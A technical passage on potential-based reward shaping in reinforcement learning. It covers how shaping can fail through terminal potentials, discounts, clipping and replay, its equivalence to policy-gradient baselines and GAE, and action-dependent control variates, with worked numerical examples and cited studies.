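Before this proof, some researchers believed that the potential had to converge before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it does not have to, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never converged. When the potential changes, however, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the agent's starting values, because those values cannot reflect later changes in the potential. An agent given shaping rewards and one given starting values may therefore explore differently, even if, in single-agent problems,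 both eventually reach the same best policy.

Trainers can also learn a changing potential from arbitrary advice, which raises difficulties of its own.

### What breaks the cancellation

The proof assumes that every potential the agent receives is paid back in full. Ordinary training code can violate this in several ways.

The telescoping sum leaves a final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on the state where the episode ends and therefore on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from a state whose potential is zero. One exit gives no reward and leads to a state with a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever $\gamma$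 exceeds about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the last move, but the same imbalance can arise one step earlier, between the states that lead to the exits. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops solves this, because the final move then cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another episode that passes through it.

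This rule also explains why a constant reward can lead an agent to put off finishing. A reward of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$ is potential-based shaping with a potential of $-10$ everywhere, since $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$. With a potential of zero at the end, the last move must earn 10 instead of 1. The extra 9 equals the discounted value of the rewards the agent gives up by finishing, so it no longer gains from delay.

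Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to episodes that end at a time limit. If the code treats the time limit as an interruption and uses a critic to estimate the rest of the return, the final state should keep its usual potential, because an accurate estimate already includes the $-\Phi(s_T)$ that cancels it. Without either correction, the error is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which is small in a long episode with strong discounting but does not shrink when $\gamma = 1$.

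**A mismatched discount.** The discount in $F$ must be the one the learner uses, a condition that Devlin and Kudenko state explicitly. If the learner discounts by $\beta$ instead, and the final potential is zero, the total becomes

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \beta^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

When $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$, the agent earns extra reward for each step it spends in a state with a positive potential. In the corridor, a trainer might forget the discount and use $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the agent still discounts by 0.9. The agent then earns a tenth of $\Phi(M)$ per lap, so the size of the bonus matters again, and shuttling beats going straight once $\Phi(M)$ exceeds about 2.1.

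Many training programs clip, or cap, large rewards to keep learning stable. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a cap can let an agent gain reward by breaking something and then repairing it. Suppose each shaping reward is limited to between −0.3 and 0.3. If the agent breaks something and the potential falls by 0.6, it loses only 0.3. If it then repairs the damage in two steps worth 0.3 each, it ends where it began with a net gain of 0.3. In the recorded training data, steps with negative shaping were rare, at 0.4% in one environment and 3.3–5% in another, and no agent appeared to exploit the cap. But the uncapped version performed best in one of the tests, so the cap may not have been worth using.

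Normalising rewards by dividing them all by the same constant is harmless. But programs often divide by a running estimate of the rewards' spread, which changes during training, so a potential added under one scale and subtracted under another does not cancel exactly. Subtracting a running average acts like a constant reward per step, which can again favour shorter or longer episodes. Bahrpeyma recommends monitoring the task reward and the shaping reward separately, because normalising their sum can change their relative weight.

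Some algorithms save past moves and train on them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a move was saved, its stored shaping reward is out of date. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three ways of dealing with this. Updating $\Phi(s')$ but keeping the old $\Phi(s)$ breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both under the current potential gives valid shaping at that moment, but the learning problem changes slightly after every revision. Storing both original potentials preserves the cancellation along the original episode, but the learner then trains on a mixture of moves scored under many different potentials. In the last two cases the critic's training targets keep changing, and Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which does less harm. Algorithms that discard experience after each update avoid the storage problem, though a changing potential can still destabilize their critics.

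### The same best policy, reached faster or not at all

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much of this matters in practice. They used PPO to train agents on two small grid-worlds with a reward only at the goal. One grid was crossed by a wall with a single opening. In the other, the barrier was lava, which ended the episode if the agent stepped into it. The agent saw only a patch of squares around it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles, both as negative numbers that rose to zero at the goal. As a control, some agents received the straight-line bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away.

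The table shows average results over ten runs with a 7×7 view.

| Shaping | Final success, wall | Final success, lava | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 97% | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 98% | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0% | 0% | 8% |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus, which rewarded moving toward the goal but did not penalize moving away, learned either task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two squares forever was worth about 2, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. Adding a penalty for moving away, based on the same distances, made both tasks learnable.

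The two potentials have the same theoretical guarantee, but only the shortest-path one helped with the lava. Unshaped agents mostly failed there because they couldn't find the opening, and the straight-line potential often pointed into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was only just statistically significant with the 7×7 view ($p = 0.0499$), but clearer with a 5×5 view ($p = 0.007$). This potential used a complete map that the agent could not see, so part of its advantage may come from that information.

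The early deaths are a side effect of the zero-potential rule. All the potentials were negative, so a step into the lava raised the potential to zero and earned a reward, just as a step into the goal did. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5 in straight-line shaping, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the agent earns the same shaping total whether it dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has rarely seen the goal has little reason yet to prefer the longer route, so policy invariance is not enough when mistakes during training are harmful.

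Some failures remain unexplained. With the smaller view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to get past the wall, although every unshaped agent did. The 3 that failed went round in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was the discount: when $\gamma = 0.99$ and the potential is negative, an agent that stands still receives a positive shaping reward of $-0.01\,\Phi(s)$ at every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to every potential except the goal's, which stayed at zero. This turned the small positive reward into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed. The critic may have had trouble learning values that depended on a position missing from its input, or the reward normalisation may have been at fault, but they tested neither explanation.

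### Potentials from vision-language models

Potential-based shaping still requires someone to define the potential, and a distance is not always easy to define. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) derived the potential from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They gave the model pairs of pictures from training and a one-line description of the goal, and asked which picture was closer to it. They used the answers to train a small network to score pictures, then mapped its scores to the range from 0 to 0.9 to get the potential. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, so success still earned a positive reward after the agent's potential was subtracted.

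Müller and Kudenko tested this on simulated robot arms that had to press a button, open a window or operate parts of a kitchen. Over five runs per task, the agents learned faster on average than with the task reward alone. When the network's score was instead added directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks. In the button task, the learned potential worked better than a dense reward written by hand, although the model had judged only 59% of picture pairs correctly.

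The guarantee makes such errors less harmful. In two other tasks, the model's judgements were no better than chance, but the shaped agents still did slightly better than unshaped ones. In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. The agents started slowly but still learned to open a door.

However, the argument has a gap. The potential changed throughout training, and the algorithm learned from stored moves, recomputing their shaping rewards after each change. Bahrpeyma notes that the published description does not make clear whether the recomputation replaced both potentials in each stored move or only one. Even if it replaced both, the proof for changing potentials does not directly apply. The experiments suggest the method is robust, but they do not prove that the guarantee holds.

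Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, applied a similar idea to language models that do household tasks and science experiments in text-based worlds. They prepared a list of milestones for each task from one successful example. They then used a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge which milestone the agent had reached, and that milestone determined a potential between 0 and 1. Compared with GRPO trained only on success or failure, the method raised success rates in all six combinations of model and environment by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, with the largest gain from 66.4% to 74.7%.

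Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave up policy invariance to get this result. They discounted the agent's rewards more steeply than the potentials in $F$, so the potentials of intermediate steps stayed in the return and rewarded early progress. They also kept the potential at the end of the episode, so a failed attempt that got further earned more. If they had used the same discount for both, the intermediate potentials would have cancelled. Apart from the final potential, shaping would then have added only $-\Phi$ of the current state to the return from each step, which is a baseline.

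## Why cancelling rewards act as a baseline in a policy gradient

With a potential of zero at the end of the episode, the discounted shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. The shaped return from that step is therefore

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

REINFORCE multiplies this return by the score of the action just taken, so its gradient estimate becomes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big[\,G_t - \Phi(s_t)\,\big].$$

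This is REINFORCE with the baseline $b(s) = \Phi(s)$. The potential depends only on the agent's state before it acted, so it adds nothing to the average update. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) states this as a general equivalence between shaping and baselines. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result and adds that shaping can make the updates noisier.

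The equivalence holds for every episode, not only on average. If two agents start with the same policy and play the same episode, and one receives potential-based shaping while the other receives no shaping but subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from each return, their updates are identical. The shaping reward for a move depends on the state it led to, so by itself it can indicate whether the move was good, but in a full return the next shaping reward cancels that information.

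The equivalence still holds in the many programs that leave out the factor $\gamma^t$, because the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero at each step separately. The final potential matters more, because a nonzero constant $c$ adds $\gamma^{T-t}c$ to the return, which depends on when the episode ends. This term is harmless if $\gamma = 1$ or all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it biases the gradient. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues write their proof for any constant $c$ before setting it to zero.

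Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that policy invariance also holds when the optimal policy chooses actions at random, as long as the potential depends only on the state.

### One decision with good and bad advice

Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which returns 1, and action B, which returns 0. It chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, where the logit $w$ starts at zero, so both actions are equally likely. The score is $0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If the starting state has potential $\Phi$, the update to $w$ is $0.5(1-\Phi)$ after A and $0.5\,\Phi$ after B. The average update is 0.25 for every $\Phi$, and the variance is $(\Phi - 0.5)^2/4$.

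| Potential | Update after A | Update after B | Average | Variance | Decisions needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 100 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | +2.5 | 0.25 | 5.0625 | 8,100 |

A potential of 0.5 removes all the noise. With a potential of 5, each time the agent tries A, it becomes less likely to choose A again, even though A is the better action. The larger updates after B make up for this on average, but the agent needs 81 times as many decisions to estimate the gradient as accurately as it would without shaping.

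Any potential between 0 and 1 reduces the noise in this example, and any potential outside that range increases it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues show more generally that, for a single decision, a positive potential always adds noise if it is more than twice the return of every available action.

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits Dayan with analysing, in 1990, how a baseline affects variance in two-action problems like this one. It also contrasts baselines with heavier discounting, which reduces noise but introduces bias.

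In longer tasks, even a perfect potential leaves some noise. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the variance of a policy gradient into parts due to the states the agent visits, the actions it chooses there, and what happens afterwards. A baseline affects only the part due to the choice of action. When they trained a simulated humanoid using full discounted returns, the noise from later events, which a better potential could not have reduced, was much larger than the action noise that remained after subtracting an accurate value baseline.

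### What unbiased advice cannot do

Now suppose the agent must make ten such decisions in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode with no reward, and ten right ones earn a reward of 1. There is no discounting, and each decision has its own logit. If each choice has a 50% chance of being right, the agent succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. The true gradient for the first logit is half the success rate, or about 0.0005.

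An unbiased estimate must have this average, however good the advice is. With 100 decisions instead of ten, the gradient would be about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Raising the learning rate would make the steps larger, but it would also magnify the noise.

In a failed episode, the task return is zero, so the first update is $-\Phi(s_0)$ times the score. If the potential is positive, this makes the agent less likely to repeat its first choice, whether that choice was right or wrong, because $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every choice.

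This limits even $V^*$, the expected return under the best policy, which seemed the ideal potential earlier. Here $V^*$ is 1 in every state until the episode ends, because a perfect agent always succeeds. The real agent almost always gets a return of 0, so subtracting 1 makes nearly every update large. The variance of the first update rises from about 0.00024 to 0.25, roughly a thousandfold. For this reason, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues warn against using the optimal value function as a baseline for a poor policy.

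By contrast, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, call the same potential optimal for assigning credit, because only the best actions avoid a negative expected shaped reward. They argue that any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore penalise an action as soon as it earns a negative reward. In the ten-decision task, a right choice earns 0 and a wrong one earns $-1$ immediately.

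The disagreement comes from how much of the future reward the agent counts. If it credits the first choice with only the immediate shaped reward, the update is 0 after a right choice and $+0.5$ after a wrong one, since reducing the probability of the wrong choice increases $w$. The average is 0.25, about 500 times the true gradient. With the full return, the agent also attributes every later mistake to the first choice, and it almost always makes one.

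The larger estimate is biased because it is the gradient of the probability of getting the first decision right, rather than all ten. In this task, raising that probability also raises the probability of getting all ten right. But if the potential overrated a wrong turn, the estimate could be just as large and point the wrong way.

When success is very rare, reducing the noise in the gradient estimate is not enough. The agent can accept some bias by cutting off the return before the potentials cancel or by relying on a critic. It can start from a policy that already succeeds sometimes, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations. Or it can collect different data, for example by starting some episodes near the goal.

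### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, lets the trainer choose how much of the cancellation to keep. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, present it as a form of reward shaping in which the potential is the critic's own estimate $V(s)$. The shaped reward is then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

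which is the one-step estimate of the advantage described earlier.

If the agent adds up these shaped rewards with the usual discount $\gamma$, the later values cancel and leave $G_t - V(s_t)$, the return minus a baseline. GAE adds them up with a steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

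Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \Big[\, r_{t+l} + (1-\lambda)\gamma\, V(s_{t+l+1}) \Big] - V(s_t).$$

The final $-V(s_t)$ is still a baseline, but the later values no longer cancel completely. A fraction $1-\lambda$ of each one remains, so the critic's value estimates for the states that follow an action affect the update.

With $\lambda = 1$, the remainders vanish and the estimate is unbiased however poor the critic is. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent uses only $\delta_t$. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the estimate is unbiased if the critic gives the exact value of every state under the current policy, but errors in the critic generally cause bias. Suppose the earlier critic, which overrates a dead end by 0.2, is right about every other state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess credit for entering the dead end falls from 0.198 when $\lambda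 = 0$ to about 0.01 when $\lambda = 0.95$.

Accepting this bias removes most of the noise from the distant future. Rewards more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away have little effect, and setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 reduces this horizon from 100 steps to about 17. The agent loses little useful information if the critic is good. With an exact critic, an action changes the expected shaped reward only at the step where the agent takes it, because the value of the next state already includes the action's later consequences.

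Schulman and colleagues aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward, so they treat $\gamma$ as another way to reduce noise. A $\gamma$ below 1 then biases the gradient estimate even when the critic is perfect, which may be why the best $\lambda$ in their experiments was usually lower than the best $\gamma$. On a pole-balancing task, averaged over 21 runs, the best results came from $\gamma$ between 0.96 and 0.99 and $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, they came from $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot learned a fast, stable gait from 5.8 days' worth of simulated experience.

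A little bias helped in these tasks, but $\lambda = 0$ caused too much. The benefit of intermediate values varied by task. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ did about equally well.

Schulman and colleagues also update the policy before refitting the critic to the same batch. If they refitted the critic first and it matched the batch perfectly, every $\delta_t$ could become zero, leaving the policy with nothing to learn from.

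GAE is now a standard part of training language models with PPO. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the form that programs usually compute, working backwards from the end of the episode:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

They set the critic's value to zero at a true ending but keep its estimate when the program cuts the episode short. This matches the rule for potentials at time limits.

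### How a potential affects an agent with a critic

A trainer can add potential-based shaping to an agent that already uses GAE. Let $U$ be the critic that such an agent learns from its shaped rewards. Its one-step estimate is

$$r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t).$$

An unshaped agent would compute the same estimate if its critic were $U + \Phi$. So when $U$ starts near zero, shaping has the same effect on the policy as starting the critic at $\Phi$. This is the policy-gradient counterpart of Wiewiora's result for Q-learning.

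When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's errors affect the average update, so the potential can change that average as well as the noise. This helps explain why PPO agents in the lava grid did better with one potential than with another, although both had the same guarantee. The effect is temporary because $U$ learns to correct the potential's errors, and $U + \Phi$ approaches the true value of the current policy. In the ten-decision task with $\lambda = 0$ and $\Phi = V^*$, the average update starts at 0.25 and would fall to the true gradient of 0.0005 if the critic became accurate before the policy improved.

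With a critic, adding a constant to the potential can also affect learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, study this for Q-learning. If all the Q-values start at $Q_0$, the first update to an action raises its value only if

$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0.$$

An agent that usually picks the highest-valued action will tend to repeat an action after an update raises its value, and to try something else after an update lowers it.

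They demonstrated this on a 25×25 grid using $V^*$ itself as the potential. The agent soon found a good route when the Q-values started at zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or $-1$. Starting at 1 made every action look worse than expected, so the agent had to try them all. With a start of $-1$, a bad action could look good as soon as the agent tried it. They argue that the best start is just below zero, where the best actions look better than expected and the others look worse.

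Changing the starting values of a neural network is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding $-b/(1-\gamma)$ to the potential of every state that does not end an episode adds $b$ to the reward for every move between such states. For a task that gives the same reward $r$ on ordinary moves, they choose

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r,$$

so that neither $r$ nor $Q_0$ affects which of these moves look good at first.

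The shift can cause problems at the end of an episode, where the potential must stay at zero. Suppose each move gives a reward of $-1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the Q-values start at zero. Then $b = 1$, and the shift lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 100. The last move therefore earns an extra 100 however the episode ends. This is the same kind of reward that drew agents into the lava early in training, but much larger. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the shift less useful when the difference between endings matters or when episodes are short.

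Scaling the potential also has limits. If reaching the goal gives 1, every other move gives 0 and the Q-values start at zero, the potential must stay between 0 and 1. A potential above 1 makes the shaped reward for reaching the goal negative, and a potential below 0 makes the shaped reward for ending the episode anywhere else positive. The range of 0 to 0.9 that the same researchers used with a vision-language model meets this condition.

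A smooth potential can also penalise progress if the steps are small. A move that raises a positive potential by $\delta$ earns a negative shaping reward whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along a route of 200 steps, or by 0.005 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every step forward in roughly the second half of the route earns a penalty. A step back earns a larger penalty, so the shaping reward is still correctly higher for stepping forward, but an agent that has tried only the step forward may switch to untested actions.

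Unlike a critic's values, a potential doesn't have to be learned from the agent's own experience. Canonaco and colleagues solve a simplified version of the task and use its value function as the potential. This sped up Q-learning in a grid of eight rooms, where the simplified version kept only the rooms and the connections between them. In three Atari games, simple networks trained with such a potential matched or beat the specialised image networks usually used for those games. They use the baseline equivalence to argue that such potentials should help policy gradients, but they tested only Q-learning methods, in which a potential acts as a starting estimate rather than a baseline.

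### Shortening the horizon

GAE shortens the horizon only when it estimates advantages. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten it in the learning problem itself. They start with a guess $h(s)$ of $V^*$, which they call a heuristic, and train the agent on

$$\tilde{r} = r + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\, h(s') \quad \text{with discount} \quad \tilde{\gamma} = \lambda\gamma.$$

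This reward has the same form as the bracket in the expanded GAE formula, with $h$ in place of the critic. When $\lambda = 0$, the agent considers only the next reward and the heuristic's estimate for the next state, and when $\lambda = 1$, the task is the original one. Cheng and colleagues raise $\lambda$ during training, so the agent relies on the heuristic at first and increasingly on its own experience.

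They divide the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. The first, the regret, comes from not having solved the short-horizon problem perfectly. The second, the bias, comes from solving that problem instead of the original one. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the regret easier to reduce but can increase the bias. If $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ everywhere, apart from a constant, then

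$$\text{bias} \le \left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 \varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $35\,\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 0.95$ and $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 0$. These are worst cases, and the bound is loose, because at $\lambda = 1$ it is still $\varepsilon$ even though the bias is zero.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, some action satisfies

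$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[h(s')] \ge h(s).$$

The true value function of any policy is improvable, even if the policy is bad. An improvable heuristic can cause bias only by underrating states that the best policy visits. A heuristic that overrates states the best policy doesn't visit can lead the agent to them, so Cheng and colleagues recommend cautious estimates when the heuristic comes from limited data.

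A heuristic can be useful even if it comes from a policy that performs badly. Cheng and colleagues compared the value functions of a random policy and a short-sighted one in a row of ten squares. The random policy earned less from the starting square, but its values rose and fell along the row in much the same way as $V^*$. The agent found the best policy even at $\lambda = 0.5$ when it used the random policy's values as the heuristic, but not when it used the short-sighted policy's values.

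They also tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per condition, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a critic on stored moves. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, agents struggled with the task reward alone or with potential-based shaping, but learned much faster with the shortened horizon. Shaping used the same heuristic, so the heuristic alone does not explain the difference. In a hopping task, performance fell when they fixed $\lambda$ above 0.98, which also suggests that the shorter horizon helped.

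The gain was small for a running robot, and a swimming robot may have settled on a worse policy. Cheng and colleagues also tuned the starting value of $\lambda$ and how fast it increased for each task, so their method had two adjustable settings that the alternatives lacked. They suggest that shaping did badly partly because it changed the scale of the values, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive. A better-scaled potential might have narrowed the gap.

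### When advice provably saves samples

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove that advice can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs by telling it where not to explore. They assume that the trainer has an estimate $\tilde{V}$ of the best possible return from each state, and that for some known factor $\beta$,

$$\tilde{V}(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde{V}(s).$$

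Gupta, Zhai and colleagues build on UCBVI, an algorithm that keeps a deliberately optimistic estimate of each action's value by adding a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The agent therefore explores actions that might still be best. Without advice, the bonus must allow for the largest return possible in an episode of $H$ steps. They scale the bonus by $\tilde{V}$ instead, and they cap the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde{V}(s)$.

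The cap lets the agent rule out whole regions. Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.8, and the left branch begins at a state where $\tilde{V} = 0.4$. If $\beta = 1.5$, the left branch can be worth at most 0.6, so after a limited number of visits the agent stops visiting it and every state it can reach only through that branch. If $\beta = 2.5$, the cap is 1.0, which is too high to rule the branch out.

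Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that grows much more slowly with training, their bound on the total return lost during $T$ episodes is proportional to

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde{V}_{\max}\,\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\tilde{V}_{\max}$ is the largest estimate and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states that the advice cannot rule out. The average loss per episode is this total divided by $T$. By this bound, ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss. The factor $\beta\tilde{V}_{\max}$ replaces a second factor of $H$, which can also be a large saving. But if a task's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the trainer already knows that no return can exceed 1, so most of that second saving does not require detailed advice.

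This method differs from potential-based shaping because the agent never receives $\tilde{V}$ as an added reward. The bound does not apply to policy gradients, and the algorithm stores its estimates in tables and knows the task reward in advance. The advice avoids the limit on unbiased estimates by changing which data the agent collects. But if $\beta$ is too small, the cap may fall below the true value of a state on the best route, and the agent may rule out that route. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues show that an agent can choose among several values of $\beta$ during training and do nearly as well as if $\beta$ were known, unless the required factor is large.

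The algorithm was tested in small mazes, with $\tilde{V}$ made by multiplying the true $V^*$ in each state by a random factor, so the advice was better than most trainers could provide. Combining the cap with the scaled bonus generally worked best, and the cap alone usually came second. Values of $\beta$ up to 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors with only one or two routes. The advice helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because it could rule out the other half. The gain was much smaller when the agent started at the opposite end from the goal, since there was little to rule out.

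## Advice about individual actions and the term that corrects its bias

People usually give advice about actions. For example, "turn left here" ranks the actions available in one state. A potential $\Phi(s)$ can't express this ranking directly because it subtracts the same amount from the return of every action in that state. The adviser instead needs a number $\phi(s,a)$ for each action in each state, higher for the actions the adviser recommends.

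Subtracting $\phi(s,a)$ from the return, as if it were a baseline, biases the gradient. The average of the subtracted part is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\phi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a \phi(s,a)\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ stays fixed while the policy changes. For a state-only baseline this was zero, because the baseline came out of the sum. Here it is the gradient of $\phi$'s average under the policy, and adding it back restores the true gradient on average:

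$$\hat g = \underbrace{\big[G - \phi(s,a)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a'} \phi(s,a')\,\nabla\pi(a' \mid s)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

This is a control variate, a standard statistical technique that subtracts a correlated quantity from a noisy estimate and adds back that quantity's known average. A state-only baseline is the special case in which the average is zero.

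### Four ways to use the same advice

In the earlier one-decision example, action A returns 1, action B returns 0, and the agent chooses each half the time. Suppose an adviser wrongly prefers B and sets $\phi(A) = 0$ and $\phi(B) = 2$. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A, the policy's average of $\phi$ is $2(1-p)$. The correction is the slope of this average with respect to the logit of $p$, which is $-2p(1-p) = -0.5$ at $p = 0.5$.

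| Use of the advice | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Subtracted, no correction | +0.5 | +1 | 0.75 |
| Subtracted and corrected | 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Added as a reward | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

Adding the bad advice as a reward reverses the gradient and teaches the agent to choose B. Subtracting it without a correction pushes the agent too hard towards A, because subtraction penalises whatever the adviser recommends. This push favours the right action only because the adviser is wrong. If the adviser rightly preferred A, with $\phi(A) = 2$ and $\phi(B) = 0$, the uncorrected average would be $-0.25$, and the agent would learn to choose B.

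With the correction, the average update is 0.25 whatever the advice, and the advice affects only the variance. The bad advice above leaves the variance at 0.0625, the same as with no advice. Accurate advice, $\phi(A) = 1$ and $\phi(B) = 0$, makes the residual zero, so every update is exactly 0.25.

A state-only baseline of 0.5 achieved the same thing, but only because there were two actions. Suppose there are three equally likely actions, each with its own logit, and only one returns 1. The best state-only baseline halves the total variance of the update, from about 0.148 to 0.074, while an accurate $\phi$ reduces it to zero.

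### What the correction costs

When there are few actions, the program can compute the correction by summing over all of them. A robot's motor forces vary continuously, so the program can't sum over them, but for some choices of $\phi$ the correction has a closed form. If $\phi(s,a) = c(s) + k(s)\,a$, its average depends on the policy only through the mean action $\mu(s)$, and the correction is $k(s)\,\nabla\mu(s)$. Q-Prop, a 2017 algorithm by Gu and colleagues, uses such a linear $\phi$, taken from a critic trained on stored moves.

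For a more flexible $\phi$, the program must estimate the correction. One common method writes the action as a mean plus scaled random noise, then differentiates $\phi$ with respect to the mean and scale. The program can draw extra actions for this estimate without gathering more experience, since the correction depends only on $\phi$ and the policy. But an imprecise estimate puts back the noise that the subtraction removed. In the extreme case, if the program estimates the correction as $\phi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s)$ from the same sampled action, the correction cancels the subtraction exactly and leaves plain REINFORCE.

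### Gains that came from bias

In 2017 and 2018, several groups reported that learned action-dependent baselines made training on simulated robots much more efficient. Tucker and colleagues used the variance decomposition mentioned earlier to ask how much noise such a baseline could remove. Let $\hat A$ be the return or advantage estimate that the program uses, and $\bar A(s,a)$ its average for a given state and action. The variance of the gradient estimate is then

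$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{later events}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a\big((\bar A - \phi)\,\nabla\log\pi\big)\big]}_{\text{choice of action}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_a[\bar A\,\nabla\log\pi]\big)}_{\text{states visited}}.$$

The part of the variance that comes from the choice of action vanishes when $\phi = \bar A$. An action-dependent baseline therefore helps only if a state-only baseline leaves much of that variance.

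In a simple task where a point mass moves in two dimensions, Tucker and colleagues could calculate each part of the noise almost exactly. A state-only baseline removed most of the action noise, and the rest was much smaller than the noise from later events, as it was on the humanoid. With GAE, which reduces the noise from later events, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped on the humanoid. But the learned one was no better than a learned state-only baseline, and both left much more noise than the perfect one. Better estimates of state values would have removed more noise than making the baseline depend on the action.

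Tucker and colleagues examined the published code to explain the earlier successes. Q-Prop's program divided the residual by its standard deviation but did not divide the correction. In the one-decision example with the bad advice, the residual returns are 1 and $-2$, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the residual's average from 0.75 to 0.5, and adding the correction of $-0.5$ gives zero, so the agent stops learning. Dividing both parts would only have changed the step size.

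More generally, multiplying the residual by a factor $\kappa$ while leaving the correction alone adds a bias of

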